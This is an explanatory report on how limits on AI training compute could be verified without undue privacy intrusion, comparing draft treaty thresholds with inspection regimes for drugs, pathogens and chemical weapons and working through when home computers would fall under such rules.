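# Verifying limits on AI development without violating privacy, from data centres to home computers

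## What a limit on AI development restricts, and what an inspector must establish

A limit on AI development is a rule, set by one or more states, that restricts how much computing anyone may use to build more capable AI systems. Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is following the rule. As of early December 2026 no binding international limit exists, but researchers have drafted several, including one with full treaty text. The checks in these drafts start with counting chips in data centres and extend to people's homes if the limit is low enough. How much a check reveals about people who have broken no rule depends on what the limit restricts and what an inspector must establish.

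### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model is a program together with a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer's machines process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust the parameters until the model's predictions improve. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, without changing the parameters. Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to the *Summary* of verification work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. So if a company claims that its chips only run models for customers, nobody can confirm this by looking at the chips.

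"Compute" is the computing power that training or inference takes. The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP: single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. The total is a product of four quantities,

C = N × r × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, r the top speed of each in operations per second, u the share of that speed which the chips reach in practice, and t the running time in seconds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which is MIRI's draft treaty, put the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Take a chip that manages 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI work. Alone it would need some 250 years for that run. Two thousand of them need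 46 days. The main processor of an office laptop is slower than an H100 by a factor of very roughly a thousand, and the graphics card in a gaming computer falls somewhere between. MIRI's view is that most ordinary processors, and most graphics cards outside data centres, are too weak to need monitoring for now, though states would have to move the line as algorithms improve.

An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have run can also use the formula to calculate the most the site could have computed, whatever its owner declares. This maximum includes both training and inference, and it is of little use if the owner has a second site.

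### Why most drafts limit compute

The simplest limit caps the size of a single training run. Scher and colleagues would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². To check such a cap, an inspector needs the total number of operations in each run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into research on new capabilities, and they model a cap of 15%. An auditor would have to sort all of the company's computing by purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for legislation to include a "speed limit". This is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, in which a company may not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. To enforce it, an inspector must know which model did which job.

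Governments fear what a model can do, not the amount of computation used to train it. But a rule forbidding any model with a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, would be hard to apply. A developer cannot tell from the plan for a training run whether the model will have that ability, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce it. Examining the finished model does not settle the question either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes many properties of leading models as hard to verify directly, even for the people who built them.

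The Board gives five reasons why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Leading models need a great deal of it, and the amount has doubled about every six months for a decade. It fills large buildings that outsiders can detect. A supplier can withhold it, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. Inspectors can measure it. Finally, it is concentrated in a few firms, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

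The number of operations is only a proxy for a model's ability. Better algorithms and data let a developer get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed cap permits stronger models each year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates verifying a cap from choosing it, since an inspector may show beyond doubt that a run stayed under a cap that was set at the wrong level.

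Some in the industry would rather measure the model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Pachocki named no initial limit. He also admits, as UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports, that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes it hard to compare their models. Amodei also prefers to block models at capability thresholds.

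*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that an inspector needs an account of a company's compute whether the limit is set on compute or on capability. If a rule requires a company to stop training until it has certain safeguards, for example, the inspector must confirm that training has stopped in every data centre the company uses, and that requires an account of its compute. On this argument, a capability rule adds a test of the model and removes almost none of the inspector's other work.

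### Where the chips are, what they are doing, and whether there are others

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, the inspector confirms that the company did the computing it reported and that the resulting models meet the rules. The inspector must also look for undeclared uses, which may take place during the spare hours of a known data centre, or in an unreported data centre or scattered collection of chips. The inspector therefore has to find out where the chips are as well as what they are used for.

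Inspectors can locate chips by visiting sites and counting them, or manufacturers can build chips that report their position. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, because the chain is narrow and a hidden site may be hard to spot. To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors need logs, measurements or a rerun of part of the work on trusted machines.

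Undeclared chips are the hardest of the three, since the inspector has to show that something does not exist. Scher and Thiergart expect that large training runs would take place in a few large data centres if there were no restrictions, but that a ban would lead cheaters to train covertly, perhaps by spreading one run over many sites. Outsiders can easily find the biggest AI data centres today, but this is a poor guide to what they could find under a treaty.

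A careful violator chooses the method that an inspector is least likely to detect. If an inspector would catch a false location report with probability 0.9, a false account of the work with probability 0.9 and a hidden site with probability 0.2, the violator builds the hidden site. The chance of detection is then 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 even if either of the other probabilities rises to 0.99. Baker and colleagues state this rule with the qualification that somebody may commit several small violations of different kinds that together amount to a large one.

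Verification ends with a finding on whether a party has complied. In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council, and those states decide what to do. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can also make refusal to cooperate a breach, so that a state gains nothing by keeping inspectors out.

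### Missed violations and false accusations

An inspector can miss a violation or accuse somebody who has kept the rule. Inspectors miss violations partly because they can check only a sample of the records. Suppose a data centre divides its records into equal pieces and the inspector re-runs k of them, chosen at random. If the owner has falsified a fraction f of the records, the chance of hitting at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − f)^k. When k is 100, that chance is about 63% if 1% of the records are false, but only about 10% if 0.1% are. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise, which is one reason they consider only projects that occupy thousands of chips for months.

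The number of false accusations grows with the number of innocent parties inspected. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 10,000 sites are in breach, and a check catches nine in ten violators but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would produce nine correct accusations and about a hundred false ones. Across a hundred million home computers, the same 1% would cast suspicion on a million households. An inspector can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but will then miss more violations. Inspectors can follow up each alarm at a data centre with a visit, but they cannot visit a million homes, and a false alarm there may mean a police search.

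### Whose privacy

"Privacy" here covers the different interests of households, firms and states. A household has a private life, which includes its files, its messages and the hours when its members are at home. A firm has trade secrets, such as its models' weights and its training methods, and also holds data about its users. A state has military and intelligence secrets, which can include how much compute it owns and where that compute is.

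Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality" for corporate secrets, state secrets and the privacy of individuals whose data sit in AI datasets. They say little about homes because they leave small-scale computing out of their analysis. They say a much lower threshold might be impractically intrusive on consumer hardware. But an inspector can also invade people's privacy by reading the records of a data centre that serves the public, because those records contain what people typed and what the model answered.

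States have their own reasons to be reluctant to accept verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even a data centre's location or capacity may reveal strategically valuable information. According to Baker and colleagues, governments negotiating verification have historically worried most about leaks that endanger security and less about trade secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

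| Method | Household's private life | Firm's secrets and users' data | State's military secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Little, unless the register extends to home machines | Size and growth of the firm's computing | Location and amount of the state's compute |
| Visiting data centres | Little | Equipment and layout | Capacity, and sites worth attacking |
| Checking what chips run | Users' conversations, if inspectors read the logs | Weights, code, training data | Military work on the same chips |
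| Sensing heavy computing from outside a home | Daily habits | Little | Little |
| Searching or scanning home computers | Potentially everything on them | Work files of an employer | Little, except on officials' machines |
| Interviewing staff | Little | Research plans | Secret projects |

### The position in late 2026

The heads of the leading companies now ask for some restraint. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. "Pacing" is now the common word for deliberate delay that falls short of a halt. Amodei still considers a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic was delaying the main training stage of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while continuing smaller research (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic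 Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Also on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

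Governments have committed to less. At the end of September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, is a commentary by a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. That committee's agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, whereas the accord has no legal force. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, but they say only that they "will" meet regularly to set standards. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, but they are there at its invitation.

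The United States and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

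In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, by contrast, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

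## How drug and pathogen laboratories are inspected, and how home computers differ

An agreement on AI would send inspectors onto private premises, as governments already do for drugs, germs and toxic chemicals. Some supporters of chip controls liken them to the rules on controlled medicines, as in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) cites arms control treaties only to show that such controls have precedents, and warns that the precedents do not make the job easy. US drug law is a good first comparison because it covers both pharmaceutical factories and kitchens, with quite different rules for each.

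### Registered premises

The U.S. Code requires anyone who makes or distributes a controlled substance to register every year with the Attorney General, who delegates the work to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The same rule covers "list I" chemicals, the most important precursors used to make illegal drugs. Pharmacies and others who dispense drugs register for one to three years at a time. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a separate registration for each place of business. Patients who hold medicine for their own use do not have to register.

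Registration gives inspectors a list of addresses and legal grounds to enter them. The U.S. Code's *Administrative inspections and warrants* (2015) allows routine inspection of "controlled premises", meaning places where registered persons may lawfully hold, make or distribute controlled substances, and places that keep the required records. An inspector there may copy the records, examine the equipment, count the stock and take samples, but may not inspect financial data, prices, or sales data other than shipments unless the owner agrees in writing. The inspector can therefore compare the drugs that came in with those that went out without seeing most of the firm's commercial information.

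Before entering, the inspector states the purpose of the visit, then shows credentials and hands over a written notice. The owner can then consent or insist on a warrant. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative Inspections*, the owner gives consent, wherever possible, by signing a statement before two witnesses. In it, the owner acknowledges the right to refuse the inspection or to withdraw consent while it is under way.

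If the owner refuses, the inspector asks a judge for an administrative warrant. For this kind of warrant, the statute defines "probable cause" as "a valid public interest in the effective enforcement" of drug law, whereas in a criminal search it means good reason to believe that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. The application must give the date of the last inspection, if there was one, but need not allege wrongdoing. An owner who obstructs the warrant commits an offence and may be arrested. Inspectors come during business hours, and the warrant lapses after ten days unless a judge extends it. The DEA aims to visit the makers of the most tightly controlled drugs once a year and bases its decisions about most other visits partly on the firm's record.

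Licensed drug laboratories can be inspected because their owners chose a regulated trade and accepted inspection along with the licence. A kitchen used to make methamphetamine is not a controlled premises, since nobody may lawfully make drugs there. Without consent or an emergency, police need an ordinary search warrant to enter it, with criminal probable cause for that address. Home computers are in the same legal position today because their owners hold no licence. A government could require one, which would make the household a registrant in name, but the household would not have chosen to enter a regulated trade as a drug manufacturer does.

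### Pseudoephedrine and the kitchen laboratory

Police cannot ask for a warrant until something points them to a particular house. In methamphetamine cases, the ingredients sometimes led them there. Small American laboratories relied on pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in common cold medicines, and the government tried to track it from importer to individual buyer.

Importers and exporters of listed chemicals must tell DEA who their customer is before a shipment, and must report again within 30 days of completing it. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, signed in 2006, extended record-keeping to retail sales. A customer may buy 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams in 30 days. The customer must show photo identification and sign a logbook with their name, address and the time of sale, and the shop must keep these records for at least two years, according to DEA's leaflet for retailers,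 *Preventing the Retail Diversion of Pseudoephedrine*. The leaflet equates the daily limit with 73 tablets of 60 mg, so the monthly limit is about 180 tablets, enough to last an adult 45 days at the usual maximum of four a day. The limit is therefore more than one person with a cold can use, and most buyers lose only a few minutes and some privacy.

Commenters disagreed about how much the logbooks intruded on privacy. DEA's final rule in the Federal Register (2020) reports that five of the 18 parties who commented on the interim version worried about exposure of the logbooks. In a paper book, each customer can read earlier customers' entries. One pharmacist called the identity check itself an invasion of privacy, while another commenter thought that a purchase revealed little, because people take the medicine for many conditions. The statute restricts who may see the logs, but DEA declined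 to define "access" and "share" and said that it had no discretion over what the buyer must write down. Each entry is short, but nearly all the people recorded in the logbooks are innocent.

The number of home laboratories fell steeply at first. Police recorded over 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004, when states began to restrict pseudoephedrine sales, and about 7,000 in 2007, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. ("Incidents" include dump sites and finds of chemicals or glassware as well as working laboratories.) Federal, state and local officials attributed the fall mainly to the restrictions. The number then rose to more than 15,000 in 2010, which officials blamed on a simpler method that needed less pseudoephedrine and on groups of buyers who each stayed within the legal limit and pooled their purchases. Of the laboratories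 seized from 2008 to 2011 whose capacity police recorded, 87% could make less than two ounces.

By the end of 2012, 19 states had electronic systems that linked the logbooks and could block a sale above the limit. They enforced the limit well enough, but GAO found that they had not reduced laboratory incidents. When buyers pool their purchases, each purchase stays within the limit, so the systems have nothing to block. Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Incidents fell in both states, and GAO concluded that the rule had probably helped, though it lacked the data to determine the cost and inconvenience to honest patients. Governments face the same choice when limiting small quantities of compute. If the limit applies to each buyer, buyers can pool their purchases, and the government can stop them only by learning more about everyone or by making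 compute harder for everyone to get.

The record on the drug's supply is less encouraging. DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* put seizures of US laboratories at their lowest level in 15 years, and DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* describes a "precipitous decline". The later report attributes this to competition from Mexican groups, whose industrial-scale production American producers could not match in quantity or quality. Over 98% of the seized samples in DEA's 2023 profiling work were made by a route that starts from a different chemical. Average purity stayed near 95%, and US authorities seized 133 tonnes of the drug in 2024. Deaths involving stimulants of this kind rose every year from 2011 to 2023, reaching 36,251, then fell in 2024.

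So the purchase limits probably closed many dangerous home laboratories in their first years, but the later decline in laboratories is poor evidence that the limits worked. They did not make methamphetamine scarce, yet an agency that judged them by the number of laboratories it found would have reported success in 2007 and again in 2019. Inspectors enforcing a compute limit could be misled in the same way if developers moved their training to a country outside the agreement.

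### Pathogens: custody, DNA orders and a treaty without inspectors

The US Federal Select Agent Program applies the licensing model to several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly. A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must register, keep an inventory and report any loss or theft. The FBI checks every person who will have access. Registration lasts at most three years, and inspectors may arrive without notice and copy records. The programme covers a little over 200 organisations, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The programme exempts small amounts of listed toxins, much as draft AI agreements exempt small amounts of compute.

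Inventories are less reliable for detecting theft of germs than theft of drugs. A missing kilogram of a chemical shows up in the records, but someone can take a trace of a living culture and grow more elsewhere without removing a single vial. The programme therefore relies heavily on controlling who has access, which also has limits. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist with authorised access at a US Army laboratory. A National Research Council panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove this.

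A second check takes place at companies that make DNA to order. Someone who wants a pathogen's genes may not need the pathogen, since these companies can make the genes from a written sequence. Many large suppliers screen their customers and compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. Screening has to protect both the order, which may contain a drug company's unpublished research, and the list, which is too sensitive to share with every supplier.

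SecureDNA, a free service run by a Swiss foundation, uses cryptography to protect both. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping fragments. For each fragment x it computes H(x), a number that stands for the fragment, and raises it to a random secret power r. It sends the result to a group of key servers, which together hold another secret power, k. They apply k and send the number back, and the supplier's software removes r:

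H(x) → H(x)^r → H(x)^(rk) → H(x)^k.

The arithmetic uses a mathematical group where anyone can raise a number to a power but nobody can feasibly work out which power somebody else used. The database of hazards holds H(h)^k for every dangerous fragment h. H(x)^k matches H(h)^k only if x and h are the same fragment, apart from coincidences too rare to matter. The key servers receive only H(x)^r, which looks random. A thief who copied the database would not get a readable list, because testing a guess requires the key servers, which can refuse a flood of queries. If a fragment matches, the supplier has to look at the order and ask the customer questions.

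SecureDNA's method would not work on home computers because it searches for known DNA sequences, and a forbidden training run contains nothing comparable to search for. It uses the same multiplications as a permitted run and breaks the rule by how many it performs. DNA customers also already send their orders to a supplier, whereas the owner of a home computer sends nothing to anyone. Even for DNA, the list may lack a new sequence that does the same harm as a known one, and the method does not cover orders from suppliers who do not screen.

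The Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty in force since 1975, bans states from developing or holding biological weapons, but it set up no body to check compliance. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat, and would expose biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. Supporters, including the European Union, thought that imperfect inspections would still make cheating riskier. The talks collapsed, and states did not set up another working group with verification on its agenda until 2022.

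Inspection is difficult partly for technical reasons. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, a militarily useful stock can be small, and a laboratory can destroy it quickly. AI poses the same problems. An inspector who sees a room full of running chips learns little about what they are being used for, as with a fermenter. Scher also points out that the state owned most of the weapons covered by earlier arms control, whereas private companies own most of the AI and expect to make a great deal of money from it.

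### The Chemical Weapons Convention and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the nearest precedent for inspecting a private industry by treaty. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and ordinary uses, and sets quantities for each above which a plant must be declared and may be inspected. For the third schedule, which covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, plants must be declared above 30 tonnes a year and are subject to routine inspection above 200 tonnes, far more than any household handles. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague give civilian plants between two and five days' notice, depending on the schedule. They compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of listed chemicals that should not be there.

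Challenge inspections cover what states have not declared. Any member state may demand one at any location in another member state, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if a three-quarters majority decides within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Under Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, the host state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team reaches its border, and must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival at the border.

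The annex also contains the best-developed rules on managed access. The host may clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. It may open only some buildings, which the inspectors choose at random, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive room. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the doubt another way. A chemical company can therefore keep its recipe secret while the inspectors establish that it is not making nerve agent.

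The treaty also makes allowance for national constitutions. The host must provide "the greatest degree of access", taking account of any constitutional obligations on property rights or on searches and seizures, but may not use those obligations to conceal a violation. When the US Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it specified that if an owner refuses entry, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. Drug law makes the same distinction between a registered factory and a suspected kitchen laboratory. Probable cause could be hard to show in practice, because a foreign government's accusation may rest on intelligence that it will not show to an American judge.

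Nobody knows how well challenge inspections work, because no state requested one in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments have preferred quieter requests for clarification or technical help. The procedure may have deterred violations, or states may have considered the accusation too risky to make. Drafts of an AI agreement still rely on challenge inspections. Scher describes using them at suspected secret data centres, following the Convention's model, and Scher and colleagues list them among the ways to find undeclared chips.

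The timetable would work less well for AI than for chemical weapons. Some residue of a nerve agent may remain in pipes and concrete after five days of cleaning, but a developer could easily stop a training run and delete its files in that time. Five days would hardly be enough to remove the chips from a large data centre unnoticed. A challenge inspection could therefore show that undeclared chips exist, but would be much less likely to show what they had been used for.

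### Laboratories and home computers on six points

The table compares laboratories with home computers, and adds large AI clusters because these resemble factories in most respects.

| | Drug or pathogen laboratory | Home computer | Large AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised equipment | Usually, but not in kitchen laboratories | No | Yes |
| Consumable inputs | Chemicals, cultures, ordered DNA | Electricity | Electricity in bulk |
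| Physical traces | Waste and residues from drugs; few from pathogens | Heat and power use while running | Large building, heavy power supply |
| Number of sites | Hundreds of licensed makers; thousands of illegal kitchens | Over 100 million in the United States | Few enough to visit |
| Private life exposed by a search | Little at a firm, much in a home | Potentially everything on the machine | Users' conversations, if inspectors read them |
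| Copying the product | Drugs no, pathogens yes | Yes | Yes |

In both chemistry and computing, equipment is more useful for identifying industrial operations than home ones. DEA keeps track of machines that press tablets, because few people have an innocent reason to own one. But GAO describes methamphetamine as something that anyone can make from household goods, so ordinary kitchen equipment doesn't show that someone is making it. Biology is moving in the same direction. A bench-top DNA synthesiser produces short stretches of DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside supplier sees the sequence unless the maker builds screening into the machine. In computing, Astral Codex Ten gives the price of an H100 as $40,000, and few households own one. A family computer has many ordinary uses, so owning one is not evidence of prohibited AI development.

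The difference in consumable inputs seems to me the most important for inspectors, but it is a difference in timing.

A drug laboratory uses up its ingredients and must keep buying more, and each purchase could be noticed. If each purchase carries a 2% risk of detection, fifty purchases carry a risk of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The owner of a computer runs that 2% risk once, when buying it, and can then compute for years. The computer continues to consume only electricity, and a meter reading does not show whether the electricity went to training, a video game or an electric heater. The contrast has limits, since methamphetamine producers evaded controls on one ingredient by switching to another.

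Drug laboratories leave traces that remain after they close. The DEA estimates, as cited by GAO, that making a pound of methamphetamine produces five to six pounds of toxic waste, and the vapours soak into walls and can contaminate a house for years. Pathogen work is much harder to notice. In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, found an unlicensed laboratory with pathogens in a warehouse after noticing a garden hose sticking out through the wall. A computer gives off heat and draws power while it works, but afterwards it leaves only files, which the owner may have encrypted or deleted. A large data centre is easier to detect because it uses so much power. According to Scher, one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town.

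There are too many homes to inspect routinely. Inspectors can visit a couple of hundred pathogen laboratories every three years. Even in 2004, the worst year for home drug laboratories, there was at most about one recorded incident for every 4,000 American households that own a computer today. An inspector visiting homes at random would have disturbed thousands of innocent families for each laboratory found. Police had to find laboratories through purchases, waste, fires and tips, and a violator with a home computer produces few of these clues.

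A laboratory can also be searched more narrowly than a computer. A chemical test shows whether a sample contains a substance without revealing anything about the owner's marriage or politics. Under managed access, the host may log off its computers, because the inspectors have come for the chemicals and the computers hold unrelated secrets. In an AI inspection, the inspectors search the computer itself, and the evidence is on the same disk as the family's letters, photographs and medical records. This contrast is weaker for kitchen laboratories, since police who search a house for drugs see the whole house, and for AI clusters that hold users' conversations.

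A large AI cluster is easier to control than a home computer in every respect except copying. A drug maker has to produce every gram, so police who seize a shipment remove it from the market. Pathogens multiply, but a thief still needs a live sample and the skill to grow it. The weights of a finished model are a file that anyone who has it can copy perfectly at almost no cost and send abroad before an inspector arrives, after which seizing the original achieves little. Running the largest models still takes expensive hardware, which inspectors can look for after a leak. Smaller models don't need such hardware, so inspectors have to stop the training run before it ends.

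## The size threshold, and when home computers would fall under it

A treaty that requires inspections of large AI clusters but exempts households needs a size threshold. MIRI's draft of November 2025 sets it at the combined speed of 16 H100 chips. Owners of anything faster must declare it and accept monitoring, but people may keep slower hardware at home. Hardly any household comes near the threshold today, but states would have to lower it as training methods improve, so it may cover some home computers a few years later.

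### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues combine the cluster size threshold with a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before starting a monitored run, a developer would have to show inspectors the code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could do a training run below 10²² FLOP without permission.

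A separate limit covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and had published the weights of many of them. People could keep using these models, but the draft bans further training (post-training) that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 16 bits or, less accurately but about twice as fast, in 8 bits. Under the draft, each 8-bit operation counts in full, so a developer cannot halve the total by switching to 8 bits.

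MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls the choice of 10²⁴ FLOP as the limit a gamble and compares it to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. Formulas called scaling laws predict how a model's errors in guessing text shrink as its training grows, but they don't show at what point a model could, for example, do AI research by itself. They also hold only while training methods and data stay the same. MIRI therefore chose a limit well below the largest runs of 2025, whose models it does not yet consider dangerous in the relevant sense. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, which a company can afford far more easily than a hobbyist.

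### What counts as a cluster

The unit of the cluster line, one H100-equivalent, is a speed of 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. To compare chips that work at different precisions, the draft uses a rating familiar from US export controls:

rating = 2 × M × b,

where M is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number that the chip multiplies. The factor of 2 is there because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. For the H100 the rating is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits the chip takes twice as many steps on numbers half as long, so its rating stays the same.

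A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any "networked cluster", with a combined rating above 16 times that of the H100, or 253,440. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second;
- somebody has networked them "to perform workloads together".

Scher and colleagues say that three servers with eight H100s each in one building would qualify, for example, as would every supercomputer. Their definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and may include hardware designed for other purposes, because there is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other chips.

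The definition is broad enough to cover some odd cases. Suppose a fast gaming card has a third of an H100's rating. A gaming café with fifty such machines would be a covered cluster because they are all in one building, even though its customers only play games. Inspectors could settle that case with a visit or an exemption. Private homes would be harder to deal with. The condition about performing workloads together sets no minimum connection speed or maximum distance, so 49 people in 49 towns who lend their gaming cards to one training project would jointly form a covered cluster. The draft requires states to ensure that every such cluster is in a declared facility, so in effect it forbids the project. The definition therefore already applies in law to home computers if enough of them work together. Inspectors would have little chance of noticing such a cluster, because none of the 49 homes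 contains anything unusual.

A cluster of 16 H100s is hard to find even when it is all in one building. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It chose that threshold mainly because few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because 16 are too slow to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a convenient time.

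Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would draw the line at about half that size. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose that nobody should own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s. This would not affect a family with several gaming computers. Each of those has a GPU, or graphics processor, but the limit is set in H100s, and nine H100s cost at least $270,000 when they wrote. They favour a low limit because one set too low would deprive a few people of interesting projects, whereas they believe one set too high could let somebody build an AI that kills everyone. That reasoning alone would always favour a lower limit, four chips over eight or one over four, so choosing a limit also requires counting the harm to owners. That harm is small at eight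 H100s but would be much greater at one gaming card.

Under MIRI's draft, the threshold could also change without a new treaty. The head of the technical body that runs the agreement may change the size of a covered cluster immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, on which the United States and China each have a veto, approves it. Scher and colleagues already mention a cut to eight. Whether home computers are covered would therefore depend on the technical body's judgement as well as on the number in the treaty.

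### How far one gaming card gets

The formula from the first section gives how long a cluster needs for a training run. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A run of 10²² FLOP would therefore take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or two years.

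Two years is very long for a training run. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, gives economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, partly because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish sooner. The prospect of better chips and methods would deter a violator less under a treaty that held them back, because waiting would bring little benefit. MIRI relies instead on the chance that somebody notices a cluster that runs for two years.

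The table gives the same calculation for smaller machines. Gaming cards differ widely in speed, so the table counts a card as a fraction of an H100. A card a third as fast as an H100 is towards the fast end.

| Hardware | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Number that crosses the cluster line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years | |
| 8 H100s | 15 days | 4 years | |
| One H100 | 117 days | 32 years | 17 |
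| One card at a third of an H100 | 351 days | 96 years | 49 |
| One card at a tenth of an H100 | 3.2 years | 320 years | 161 |

The owner of a fast gaming card could pass the monitored threshold by running the card day and night for about a year, which nobody would do by accident. Reaching the banned threshold on the same card would take more than a lifetime.

Even these figures overstate how useful gaming cards are, because training needs memory as well as speed. With common methods, a chip has to hold about 16 bytes for every parameter it trains. As a rule of thumb, the best model for a given amount of compute is trained on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. At that ratio, the best model for 10²² FLOP has about 9 billion parameters, and training it takes about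 146 gigabytes of memory.

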